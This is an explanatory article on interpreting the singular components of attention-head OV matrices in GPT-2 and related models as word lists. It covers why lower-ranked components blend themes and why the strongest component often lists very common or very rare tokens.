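# Which singular components of attention heads are meaningful, and why the lower-ranked ones often look unreadable

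## What a singular component is and how it becomes a list of words

Singular value decomposition splits an attention head, one small part of a language model, into ranked pieces, and a single multiplication turns each piece into a list of words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a neural network computes from its internal numbers, use these lists as a quick first look at what a head does, because they can get them without running the model on any text. Some lists have an obvious theme, and others look like noise.

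### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. The model first looks up a vector for each token of the input. In GPT-2 medium, the second smallest of the four versions, each vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores set the probabilities for the next token.

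A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents one property of the text and that the model uses in its computation. Superposition is when a model stores more features than the stream has dimensions. The features' directions overlap slightly, which causes some interference between them.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while the rest of a layer processes each position separately. GPT-2 medium has 16 heads in every layer. Two matrices describe each head. The QK matrix, the product of the query and key weights, determines which positions the head attends to. The model uses it to compute a score from the vectors at two positions, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The OV matrix, the product of the value and output weights, determines what the head copies. If a head gives attention weight α to an earlier position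 whose vector is x, it adds α times x·W_OV to the residual stream at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs separate cleanly. If one runs the model, records the attention weights and holds them fixed, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalization. They set this step aside because it mostly merges into the neighbouring weights. Linearity makes the OV matrix a good target for study, but one head's matrix has about 2.5 billion entries when written out as a table of every input token against every output token. In 2021 they had no settled way to summarize such a table, though they were optimistic that the right matrix decomposition would help.

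### Splitting the OV matrix

The singular value decomposition is a standard tool of linear algebra, much older than neural networks. If x is a row of 1,024 numbers, it rewrites the head's action as a sum:

x·W_OV = Σᵢ (x·uᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

Each term of the sum is one singular component. The dot product x·uᵢ measures how far the input points along the read direction uᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ, which is never negative, scales the result. The head then writes that amount of the write direction vᵢ into the residual stream. Both directions have length 1, so σᵢ alone sets the component's strength. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the same row-vector form and compare uᵢσᵢ to a key that the input either matches or does not. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) assigns the same roles to u and v in CLIP, a model that handles images and text. Papers that multiply column vectors from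 the left get identical components with the letters u and v swapped, which is worth checking before comparing results.

By convention, components are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, so component 1 is the strongest. The spectrum is the full list of singular values. A lower-ranked component has a small singular value compared with the others in the same head.

Each OV matrix in GPT-2 medium measures 1,024 by 1,024, but a head has at most 64 components. This is because the value weights reduce the 1,024 input numbers to 64 before the output weights expand them back to 1,024. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, reach the same limit by writing the OV matrix as a sum of d/H simple terms, where d is the width of the stream and H is the number of heads. For GPT-2 medium, that is 1,024/16 = 64. Software that decomposes the full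 matrix still returns 1,024 singular values, but the last 960 are zero up to rounding error, and word lists made from their directions don't describe anything the head does.

Dar and colleagues call their simple terms "subheads" and read them directly. A further decomposition is needed because subheads are not unique. Multiplying the value weights by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and the output weights by its inverse gives a different set of 64 subheads without changing the head's behavior. The singular value decomposition depends only on the product of the value and output weights, so it is the same in both cases (provided no two singular values are equal).

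The components of one head are mutually orthogonal, meaning that their read directions are at right angles to each other and so are their write directions. The decomposition can be built one component at a time. The first read direction, u₁, is the input of length 1 that the matrix stretches the most. The length of its output is σ₁, and the direction of its output is v₁. The second component is found the same way, but only among inputs at right angles to u₁. Each later search is limited to inputs at right angles to all earlier read directions, which makes the read directions orthogonal. The process ends when every remaining input gives zero.

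For the write directions it takes a short argument. Tilt the input from u₁ by a small angle θ towards u₂. The squared length of the output becomes

σ₁² cos²θ + σ₂² sin²θ + 2σ₁σ₂ sinθ cosθ (v₁·v₂).

If v₁ and v₂ overlapped, tilting the input slightly one way or the other from u₁ would make the squared length of the output larger than σ₁², and u₁ would not be the most stretched input. So v₁·v₂ must be zero. The method imposes these right angles regardless of how the model represents language. If the model stores features in overlapping directions, the components can't all line up with them, which is one source of the blended lists found low in the ranking.

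The sign of a component is also arbitrary. Replacing u with −u and v with −v leaves the head's action unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so the software may return either version. Each component yields two word lists, one for v and one for −v, because the head writes along −v when the dot product x·u is negative. Which list is labeled "positive" depends on the version the software returns, but inputs that point along u always go with the list for v, and inputs that point against u go with the list for −v.

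*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) decomposes the QK matrix in the same way, into as many components as the head has dimensions, with orthogonal directions on each side. But in a QK component the head reads along both u and v, one at the position that attends and the other at the position that receives attention, and the product of the two readings contributes to the attention score. The head writes nothing along v, so a list of promoted words has no direct meaning for a QK component.

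### From a direction to a list

A write direction is a vector of 1,024 numbers, like the residual stream itself, so it can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix. This gives one dot product for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The ten or twenty tokens with the highest results form the word list for v, and those with the lowest form the list for −v. Dar and colleagues cut the list short because people cannot read through 50,000 sorted tokens. For GPT-2 medium as a whole, the procedure still produces 24,576 components and twice as many lists.

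A token's score on such a list is the amount by which its final score would rise if one unit of v reached the end of the model unchanged, ignoring layer normalization. Later layers may use, change or cancel the head's output, and the list doesn't account for this. The procedure also returns ten tokens for any vector, including a random one.

Reading internal vectors this way began with the logit lens, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits to nostalgebraist (2020). The logit lens takes the residual stream partway up the model and applies the unembedding directly, skipping the remaining layers. The 2023 paper found this unreliable. It failed to give plausible predictions on the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and even where it seemed to work, the model could represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next. Word lists have the same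 weakness, because a head in an early layer may write information in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding cannot decode.

The logit lens requires running a model on a text, but Dar and colleagues applied the same multiplication directly to the weights. They extended earlier work on feed-forward layers to all of a model's parameters, mainly in GPT-2 medium. Millidge and Black (2022) then applied the multiplication to singular vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites them for relating the singular vectors of OV matrices to the unembedding. That paper projects the unembedding onto a head's whole subspace, which gives tokens for the head without choosing among its components.

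Researchers still use the component-by-component version. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies it to individual heads of GPT-2 and Pythia, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* extends the decomposition to feed-forward layers. Ferrando and Voita used the component-by-component version on Llama 2, where one head active on computer code has a component whose word list includes "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone".

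### A head with two components

A made-up case small enough to check by hand shows the whole procedure. Let the residual stream have two dimensions and the vocabulary four tokens, with these vectors in the unembedding: fire (0.9, 0.1), flame (0.8, 0.2), court (0.1, 0.9) and judge (0.2, 0.8). The head has two components. The first writes along v₁ = (1, 0) with σ₁ = 3, and the second along v₂ = (0, 1) with σ₂ = 1. The dot products are:

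| Token | Score on v₁ | Score on v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| fire | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| flame | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| judge | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| court | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two-word lists are "fire, flame" for component 1 and "court, judge" for component 2, and both are coherent. The singular values don't affect the lists, because multiplying every score by 3 doesn't change the order of the words, so a weak component can have as coherent a list as a strong one.

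The list for −v₁ is "court, judge", with scores of −0.1 and −0.2. A direction can promote words even while lowering their scores, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Here −v₁ lowers "fire" by 0.9 and "court" by only 0.1, so "court" becomes more likely relative to "fire". With only four words in the vocabulary, the negative list of one component must repeat the positive list of the other, but in a real model the two lists can be about quite different things.

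### What the singular value measures

The singular value is the length of the matrix's output when the input has length 1 and points along u. In the example, an input of length 1 along u₁ makes the head write (3, 0), which raises the score of "fire" by 2.7. An input of length 1 along u₂ makes it write (0, 1), which raises the score of "court" by 0.9.

The head's weights alone don't determine how often, or how strongly, real inputs point along u. For an input with x·u₁ = 0.2 and x·u₂ = 2, the head writes (0.6, 2). Court gains 1.86 and judge 1.72, while flame gains 0.88 and fire 0.74. The second component determines which words gain most, even though its singular value is a third of the first's. If most texts that reach this head are like this one, ranking by singular value puts the two components in the wrong order of importance. The ranking also leaves out the attention weight α. A head that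 gives almost no attention to the positions where x·u is large will hardly ever copy what that component could copy.

### Readable, learned, used

Calling a component "meaningful" can mean that it is readable, learned, or used. It is readable if a person or a model can correctly name the common theme in its word list or in some other description of it. It is learned if it differs from what random weights would produce. It is used if removing or changing it alters what the model does.

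The three questions need different evidence. Reading the lists helps answer the first. For the second, *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the spectra of trained weight matrices with the predictions of random matrix theory and treats departures from those predictions as evidence of learning. It finds departures among both the smallest and the largest singular values. Answering the third requires intervening on the model as it runs. *Beyond Components* (2025) does this by scaling and swapping singular directions, and reports control over which gendered pronoun the model predicts.

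A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the four-word vocabulary above, every direction in the plane except the exact diagonal puts either fire and flame or court and judge at the top. A head with random weights would look readable there, because the tokens already sit in two clusters and the theme comes from the unembedding. Only a comparison with random weights can show whether this ever happens with a real vocabulary. The opposite case, a component that is learned and used but whose word list looks like noise, is at least as plausible. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to each other, and a component may write there. A component with a perfect list about fire can also have no effect on the model, if no text ever produces an input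 along its read direction.

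## What readers of the word lists found

Later readings of these lists mostly follow Millidge and Black's 2022 reading of GPT-2 medium. They laid out each head's lists as a table, with one column per component and the strongest on the left, and looked for themes. Most of their examples come from layer 22, the second to last of the model's 24 layers (numbered from 0).

### Five heads in layer 22

| Head | Theme of the head | Themes of its components |
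|---|---|---|
| 10 | Writing and media | Writing; recordings and ways to record; journals, newspapers and reading; social media, Twitter above all |
| 15 | Organizations and groups | Playing; musicians, theatre and filmmaking; organizations and teams |
| 8 | Places | Countries, cities and localities, plus one component about computer operating systems |
| 3 | None | Frost and cold; water and rain; killing and the undead; dogs and other animals |
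| 2 | None | Punctuation patterns; several components without a visible theme |

Head 10 is the clearest example of a head that covers a broad subject, with each component covering one part of it. Millidge and Black found the same pattern in head 5 of layer 19, where separate components cover the legal topics of lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. The strongest component usually doesn't fit this pattern, because its list contains only very common or very rare tokens.

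A component's two word lists also tend to cover related topics. One component has words for hearing in one list and words for listening in the other, and a component of head 3 has fire in one and ice in the other.

The numbering in their text is inconsistent. The component about writing is the second one in their description of head 10 but the first one in a later example, probably because software counts from zero. The later example also places it in head 3, whose lists are about frost and animals. They put the fire component in head 3 in most passages but in head 1 in another. Two of the tables were originally the same picture under different labels, and the authors replaced one after a reader noticed. The themes don't depend on the numbering, but anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on the fire component should print the head's lists first.

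### Mixed heads and mixed lists

Heads 2 and 3 both lack an overall subject, but only head 2 is hard to read. In head 3, each list is easy to name, because the decomposition has separated the unrelated subjects that the head's output covers. A component is unreadable only when the decomposition leaves words from two or more subjects mixed in its list, as in head 2.

Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, printed enough lists to show both situations. The model is the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads. For every head in the last layer, the tables give the top three words for the read direction and for the write direction of the 20 strongest components, 240 components in all. (Molina numbers components from 0. The numbers below start at 1.)

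Head 3 of that layer is about jobs and industries. Component 2 reads "Dairy, farm" and writes "USDA, Dairy, cows", and component 17 reads medicine and writes doctors and hospitals. Although the head has a clear theme, component 15 mixes two subjects in both of its lists, reading "Soy, Satellite, astronauts" and writing "Soy, Satellite, transmissions".

Molina counted heads 5, 7 and 9 as not interpretable, but some of the word lists in heads 5 and 7 are easy to label. Head 5 has "record, records, Record" and "finding, find, Find", and head 7 has "ourselves, ours, our" and "system, System, systems". The lists within each of the three heads don't share a common subject, so Molina's judgment applies to the head as a whole and is little evidence about its individual components.

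Head 6 is the reverse. Molina classed it as interpretable and gave its theme as prefixes and suffixes, but a single list such as "Ry, AG, Val" or "Wh, Har, Mart" looks like noise. The list makes sense only next to the other columns, which also contain beginnings of words. Whether a reader calls a component readable can therefore depend on how much of the head they see.

The read lists also help. In head 4, whose theme is letters and numbers, the component that writes "H, H, h" has "ISTORY" at the top of its read list, and the one that writes "L, l, L" has "aughter". The head seems to link the rest of a word to its missing first letter, which a reader could not guess from the write lists alone. In head 3, component 19 reads "gun, firearm, Sheriff" but writes "ITV, Decoder, Geral". Most of these studies show only the write list, and a reader who saw only that would call component 19 noise.

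Readability doesn't decline steadily with rank in these tables either. In head 3, components 17, 18 and 20 have clear lists about medicine, boxing and gambling, and in head 4 the lists of single letters and numbers start only at component 5. But the tables stop at component 20 of 64, so they leave out most of the lower-ranked components.

### Labeling 960 directions by hand

Millidge and Black also counted by hand, but in the feed-forward layers, or MLPs, rather than in attention heads. An MLP has an input matrix, which reads from the residual stream, and an output matrix, which writes back to it. They judged the 40 strongest components of the input matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. Judging these 960 directions took about six hours, or a little over 20 seconds each.

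The readers called a direction readable if roughly 70 to 80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists that clearly mixed themes. In the early layers, they often found a vague theme among many unrelated tokens, or a theme so broad that it hardly counted as one. They tended to reject these lists too.

Readability was low for the first component, high for those in the middle and lower again towards the end of the 40. It also rose almost without interruption from the early layers to the late ones. At about layer 5 and earlier, most directions were unreadable. The readable early directions were often about the form of words: adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers, or pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. Others were loose associations, such as words typical of sports articles.

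Millidge and Black described many of their own labels as debatable, and they reported no measure of agreement between labelers. When they later had GPT-3 do the labeling, the rise and fall with rank disappeared, which they called a major inconsistency.

The count also treats a list with two clean themes, a list with one very broad theme and a list of unrelated fragments as equally unreadable. The drop after the middle could therefore come from more blending, more noise, or both. Millidge and Black's impression was that many rejected lists had either a vague theme or several subjects at once. If so, much of what looks unreadable at lower ranks has some content that one label cannot cover.

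The MLP curve should not be applied to attention heads. The MLP input matrix has up to 1,024 components, so the 40 strongest are the top 4%, whereas component 40 of a head is well past the middle of its 64. The MLP curve therefore falls among components that are still near the top of their ranking. The labeled directions are also read directions, because the input matrix only reads from the residual stream. They show which words the MLP responds to, while the usual list for a head shows which words it promotes.

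For attention heads, Millidge and Black give an impression rather than a count. They wrote that the lists often start to degrade at around component 30, and that MLP components stay readable further down. Near the start of their write-up, they also say that about 70 to 80% of the top 50 components are highly interpretable in the later layers, but the hand count they describe stops at component 40 and the GPT-3 count at component 30.

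They stopped there because of the amount of work involved. They estimated that labeling 50 components from every head in GPT-2 medium, or 19,200 directions, would take about 100 hours. Labeling all 64 at the pace of the hand count would take about 150 hours, assuming one list per component instead of two.

### Counts since 2022

Since then, no one appears to have published a count of readable attention-head components by rank. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) also uses the GPT-2 family, but it deals with MLP weights.

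*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), which is easy to mistake for such a count, decomposes the unembedding matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and prints word lists for their leading components. These components are the main axes along which the whole vocabulary varies, and they don't describe any particular head.

Miyashita scored each model's 30 strongest components by averaging the cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors of each component's top 20 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The leading components scored markedly higher than the later ones, which looks like the decline that readers report in attention heads.

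The score is weak evidence for that decline, though, because it measures how close the tokens' vectors are, and tokens with close vectors need not share a meaning. In Qwen, many of the highest-scoring lists are Korean characters that share only their script. In GPT-OSS, a list of bare numbers scores 0.28, near that model's maximum of 0.30, while a list of category nouns such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" scores 0.10.

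The arithmetic also explains part of the decline. Each token's vector is a sum of pieces, one per component, and the length of a piece is proportional to the singular value. Tokens at the top of a strong component therefore share a long piece in the same direction, which makes their vectors more similar whatever the tokens mean. Thirty components are about 1% of the 2,880 in GPT-OSS, so even the "tail" here consists of strong components.

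The closest work on attention heads, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026), treats a head's singular vectors as features that the head detects in the model's hidden states. It explains these features with an automatic method rather than word lists. This method could describe a component whose word list looks like noise. Counting meaningful components this way would measure something different from Millidge and Black's count, because a component can respond to a recognizable kind of text without promoting a recognizable set of words.

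### Readings of other models

Evidence from attention heads does support the trend with depth. Molina examined layers 0, 5 and 11 of the smaller GPT-2 and saw no pattern in any head of layer 0. Only head 10 was interpretable in layer 5, with terms from politics and chemistry, but nine of the twelve heads were interpretable in layer 11.

It isn't clear why the word lists from early layers are so hard to read. The unembedding may fail to decode what the heads in those layers write. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this weakness as the main limitation of the logit lens, and word lists share it. Or the heads may do work that has no name in ordinary language. Reading more word lists can't distinguish these explanations, because either one would make the lists unreadable.

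Molina also tested the heads by passing common nouns through each one's OV matrix. In the last layer, the results mostly matched the word lists. The punctuation head, for example, turned "time", "life" and "world" into commas and words like "the" and "and". Head 10 was an exception, because its lists are full of personal names but it returned the original noun. Molina added the head's output to the noun's own vector before decoding, so a head with a small output for that noun would give this result. The same caveat applies to layer 0, where most heads returned the noun unchanged.

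Ferrando and Voita first measured which heads of Llama 2-7B matter on different kinds of text, using 1,000 sentences of each kind. They then read the components of four heads that stood out on code or on non-English text. One of the code heads has a list made up almost entirely of forms of "return", including the Chinese character for it. The head with the list of Apple words has separate components for Java and Android. A head that was active on non-English text has a component about Australia, with "Sydney" and "Queensland" near the top of its list.

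This is better evidence than a theme alone, because the heads' activity matches the content of their lists, and the paper measured the activity without using the lists. But it shows only ten components, numbered between 1 and 6, and skips some. One of the ten is partly noise, with "function", "API" and "cursor" next to fragments such as "iesa" and "rola". These examples provide no evidence about lower-ranked components in Llama 2.

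*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* used word lists to check a result about Pythia-6.9B. The researchers gave the model a false statement, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and asked it to complete the same sentence. Some heads pushed the model towards the true answer, and others pushed it to copy the false one. The researchers then read the word lists for the components of the heads that mattered most.

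Heads that favored the true answer had clearer lists than heads that favored copying. The lists for head 18 in layer 20 are about places and languages, which fits the prompts it affected. Head 7 in layer 21 mattered for prompts about organizations, but its lists are about food, clothing and hobbies. Among the heads that favored copying, head 17 in layer 15 has lists of almost only grammatical words, head 17 in layer 16 has lists that are hard to interpret, and head 31 in layer 19 has lists that mix some geography of the United States with other material.

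In this comparison, the heads that recall facts have more readable lists than the heads that copy, but depth could also explain the difference, since the copying heads are in layers 15 to 19 and the factual heads are in layers 20 and 21. The paper cites Millidge and Black's observation that punctuation and less interpretable lists are more common in earlier layers. One head in layer 24 also doesn't fit a simple division between readable factual heads and unreadable copying heads. Its lists are very readable, with almost every word tied to English-speaking Commonwealth countries, yet it favors copying when the answer is a place and the true answer when the answer is a language.

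### How far the eye can be trusted

The readers in all of these studies knew what they hoped to find. The Pythia researchers had sorted their heads by subject before reading the lists, and they report that the places and languages in layer 20 appeared "as expected". In the copying head of layer 19, they interpreted "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" as organic and inorganic materials. All three words also begin with "al", so the component may have more to do with spelling. None of the studies describes a blind test, in which readers judge lists without knowing whether they come from a trained head or from a control. Millidge and Black looked at lists from random matrices and saw no themes, but they knew which lists were which.

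Readers also see very little of each direction, since ten tokens are 0.02% of GPT-2's vocabulary. A list of the top ten looks the same whether they score far above the rest or barely above the next thousand. Millidge and Black colored each word by its score, which helps, but most printed lists leave the scores out.

Short lists can also fill up with variants of a single word, because the vocabulary stores the same word several times, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. One of Molina's lists is "Woman, woman, woman", which could pass any threshold for a shared theme but doesn't show what else the direction is about.

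The choice of sign can also affect how readable a component looks. Molina printed only the side of each component whose write direction comes closest to any single token, and left out the other side, which may be less readable.

The findings may also depend on which heads each study examined. Millidge and Black took their main examples from layer 22, at the upper end of the range (about 15 to 22) where they found components most readable. They also included head 2 as a poor case and released a notebook for viewing any other head. Ferrando and Voita picked ten components from four heads, and the Pythia study picked heads by their effect on one task. Molina's tables are the least selective because they cover every head in a layer, but that layer is the last one, where word lists should work best.

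These choices limit what the readings can show about how common readable components are, because nobody drew a random sample of heads and judged it blind. They matter less for the claim that such components exist. Readers found them in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Pythia, and anyone can check a particular list by printing it.

A failure to see a theme is harder to interpret, because it shows only that ten or so output words, taken alone, did not suggest a name to the reader. Component 19 of Molina's head 3 looks like noise until one sees the guns and sheriffs in its read list, and the word beginnings in head 6 form a recognizable pattern only when one sees twenty columns of them.

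## Lists of very common and very rare tokens

The strongest component of an attention head usually has one of the head's least informative word lists. Millidge and Black found that in GPT-2 medium, one of this component's two lists almost always contains the most frequent tokens and the other the least frequent. A list of "the", "and", "of" and commas does not indicate the head's subject.

In the MLP layers, GPT-3's labels did not reproduce the low count that hand labelling gave for component 1, perhaps partly because of the prompt. One of the prompt's worked examples was a list of this kind, starting with "the", a comma, "and" and "a", and it gave "prepositions" as the correct answer. This would lead GPT-3 to label such lists as readable.

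In head 3 of layer 22, whose other lists cover frost, animals and fire, the top list of component 1 consists of tokens that Millidge and Black took to be the rarest in the vocabulary, including "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon". In 2023, a few months after Millidge and Black published the list, Rumbelow and Watkins described odd tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly. Raemon and CronoDAS, in *Glitch Tokens*, define such tokens as those that cause anomalous output, while Land and Bartolo (2024) define them by the cause, as tokens that are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but were rare or absent in the model's training data.

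Most directions do not put these tokens first. *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* describes an experiment equivalent to decoding 3 million random internal states of a GPT model. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never came first, including 85 of 133 known odd tokens. In a control with random token vectors, every token came first at least 16 times. Many glitch tokens therefore seem to lie inside the cloud of token vectors, where some other token always scores higher. They can still appear in the top ten or twenty, but mainly for directions that point towards rare tokens.

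### How frequency takes over a list

The unembedding vector of a token t can be split into three parts:

w_t = m + f_t g + s_t

Here m is the mean of all the token vectors and g is a direction of length 1. The number f_t rises in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency and averages zero over the vocabulary. The remainder s_t holds whatever frequency does not predict, including the token's meaning. The token's score on a write direction v is then

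w_t·v = m·v + f_t (g·v) + s_t·v.

The first term is the same for every token, so it changes neither the order of the list nor the model's probabilities. The second term can change the order. If v points partly along g, the term raises the scores of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones, and the reverse happens for −v. So one of a component's two lists can hold very common tokens and the other very rare ones.

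Suppose v = 0.6g + 0.8h, where h is a direction for fire at right angles to g, and suppose m·v = 2. Most of v is about fire, since h accounts for 64% of its squared length.

| Token | f_t | Amount along h | Score on v | Score without the frequency term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6 | 0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| and | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| fire | 1 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| flame | −1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Skydragon | −6 | 0 | −1.6 | 2.0 |

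The top two tokens for v are "the" and "and", and the top token for −v is "Skydragon". Without the frequency term, the top two for v would be "flame" and "fire". As the mix of g and h varies, "the" ranks first once g·v exceeds about 0.37, where frequency makes up only 14% of v's squared length.

A head's write directions are at right angles to each other, which helps explain why the problem is concentrated in one component. Because of this, the squared overlaps of g with all of them add up to at most 1. If component 1 has an overlap of 0.9, the squared overlaps of the other 63 components add up to at most 0.19. If those overlaps are equal, each is at most about 0.05, so token frequency has little effect on these components' lists.

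This doesn't explain why the strongest component in particular should lie along g. A plausible reason is that frequency matters for every prediction and fire for only a few, so training has more chances to strengthen a direction that carries frequency.

### Where the frequency direction comes from

Token vectors in language models tend to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions, a property called anisotropy. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) summarizes an explanation that Gao and colleagues gave in 2019. At each training step, the model has a final vector h and gives token t the probability p_t. Training then changes the token's output vector by an amount proportional to

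(y_t − p_t) h,

where y_t is 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A common token is often correct and gets many pushes towards h. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all of its pushes point away from h. Rare tokens drift in a similar direction and end up close together, whatever they mean.

This process can produce both the shared mean and the frequency part. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes related work that attributes the cone to repeated updates to rare and unused tokens, which make all the vectors drift in one direction. The paper itself argues that self-attention also contributes, so frequency may not be the only cause.

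*The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how unembedding vectors encode token frequency. They counted tokens in the Pile, a public collection of text, and subtracted the averages from both the log frequencies and the unembedding vectors. They then used least squares to find the direction whose dot product with each token's vector best predicts that token's log frequency. Across 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, this direction explained between 75% and 92% of the variance in log frequency. In Pythia, the fit was poor before training and good within a few thousand steps, so the direction is learned. Frequency also shows up clearly in the top two principal components of each unembedding, the axes along which the token vectors vary most.

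The fit leaves out the rarest 30% of each vocabulary, where glitch tokens would be. It also leaves out GPT-2, the source of most published word lists. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that most GPT-2 embeddings share one common direction. Its plots of the top two components clearly showed frequency in BERT and XLNet, but not in GPT-2. A regression over all dimensions might find a frequency signal in GPT-2 that a two-dimensional plot misses.

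Miyashita decomposed whole unembedding matrices, and in GPT-OSS-120B the leading component's top tokens include commas, "and", "the" and "to". In Gemma-2-2B, they are English and French spellings from before the nineteenth century. The old spellings could be the rare end of a frequency axis, because Miyashita printed only one sign of each component, but nobody has checked. Miyashita did not subtract the mean first, so the leading component probably largely reflects the shared mean. It is 1.9 times as strong as the next one in GPT-OSS, 3.8 times in Gemma and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

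### Long and short token vectors

A token's score is the dot product of its vector with v, so it depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Since v has length 1, the score equals the vector's length times the cosine of its angle with v. A token vector with length 4 and cosine 0.3 scores 1.2, which is higher than the 1.05 for one with length 1.5 and cosine 0.7, even though the second is much more closely aligned with v.

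*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. The paper itself measures how far a token's vector strays from its average position during training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, this distance correlates at about −0.5 with log frequency, so the vectors of common tokens stay closer to their average positions. Longer vectors make rare tokens more likely to appear at both ends of a ranking, because length magnifies both positive and negative scores.

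Tokens that rarely appeared in training can behave differently. To find glitch tokens, Miyashita splits each token's output vector into one piece per singular component and adds up the absolute sizes of the pieces. A low total means a short vector. In GPT-OSS, low-scoring tokens include a Chinese token already known to cause glitches, gambling spam, and unused vocabulary slots. In Gemma, they are mostly single characters and control codes, so a low score alone doesn't identify a glitch token.

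### What models use frequency for

Common tokens are a reasonable guess when the context offers few clues. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found MLP neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to its log frequency. They measured how much the model's loss changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its average, then repeated the measurement while holding the scores fixed along the log-frequency direction. For some neurons in Pythia 410M, this removed much of the effect, which shows that these neurons affect the loss largely by shifting scores along that direction. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 small.

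One of the Pythia neurons moves the model's predictions closer to the corpus frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. A list of rare tokens can therefore belong to a part of the model that corrects this overprediction.

Liu and colleagues measured the projection of the model's final vector onto their frequency direction. The projection falls over the course of a coherent passage but stays high if the words are shuffled. When they inserted a second article into the middle of a passage, the projection jumped and then fell again. Changing the projection directly moved predictions towards or away from the corpus frequencies, while equally large changes along random directions had almost no effect.

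They also argue that any part of a model, including an attention head, affects the reliance on frequency to the extent that it writes along this direction. On that view, component 1 of a head can have a function even if its tokens don't form a topic. The experiments with neurons and final vectors don't establish this for any particular head. Measuring the component's overlap with the frequency direction would be a first check.

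Tools that decode a model's intermediate predictions mostly return common tokens in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested whether this is a fault of the tool, using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. The researchers trained a lens with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early predictions. A list of common words from an early head may therefore accurately describe what the head writes.

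### Corrections and their costs

To find the topic, a reader can remove the frequency direction before making the list, by replacing v with v − (g·v)g. This follows an older practice with word vectors. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes one such method, All-But-The-Top, which subtracts the mean vector and then removes the top few principal components, and reports that it greatly improves results on sentence tasks.

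Removing only the top components may not be enough. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used corpus frequencies to construct the internal vector of an "average" token. They then removed one singular direction of the unembedding at a time and recorded how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing the strongest and weakest directions changed the scores most. Their measure also counts shifts that all tokens share, which would leave a word list unchanged. Still, filtering out both the strongest and weakest directions improved results on a text-embedding benchmark by up to 14.1%.

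Another option is to fit a line that predicts the tokens' scores on v from their log frequencies, and rank the tokens by their residuals. This subtracts exactly the term f_t(g·v), whereas projection removes everything along g, including any part of a token's meaning that lies there. How well the line fits also shows how much of the original list was due to frequency.

But a word's frequency is related to its meaning, which makes the regression harder to interpret. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a similar check on ten reward models, which score answers to help train chatbots. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, more frequent words scored higher in all ten models. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this held in only two. Correcting a word list for frequency can also remove real content, for example from a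 component that promotes pronouns, which are very common words.

Cosine scoring divides each score by the length of the token's vector. This removes the advantage of long vectors but not the effect of token frequency. The mean should be subtracted first, because otherwise its contribution, m·v, is divided by a different length for each token and is no longer the same for all of them. Even then, cosine scoring can raise the rank of barely trained tokens with very short vectors, and it no longer gives the scores that the model computes.

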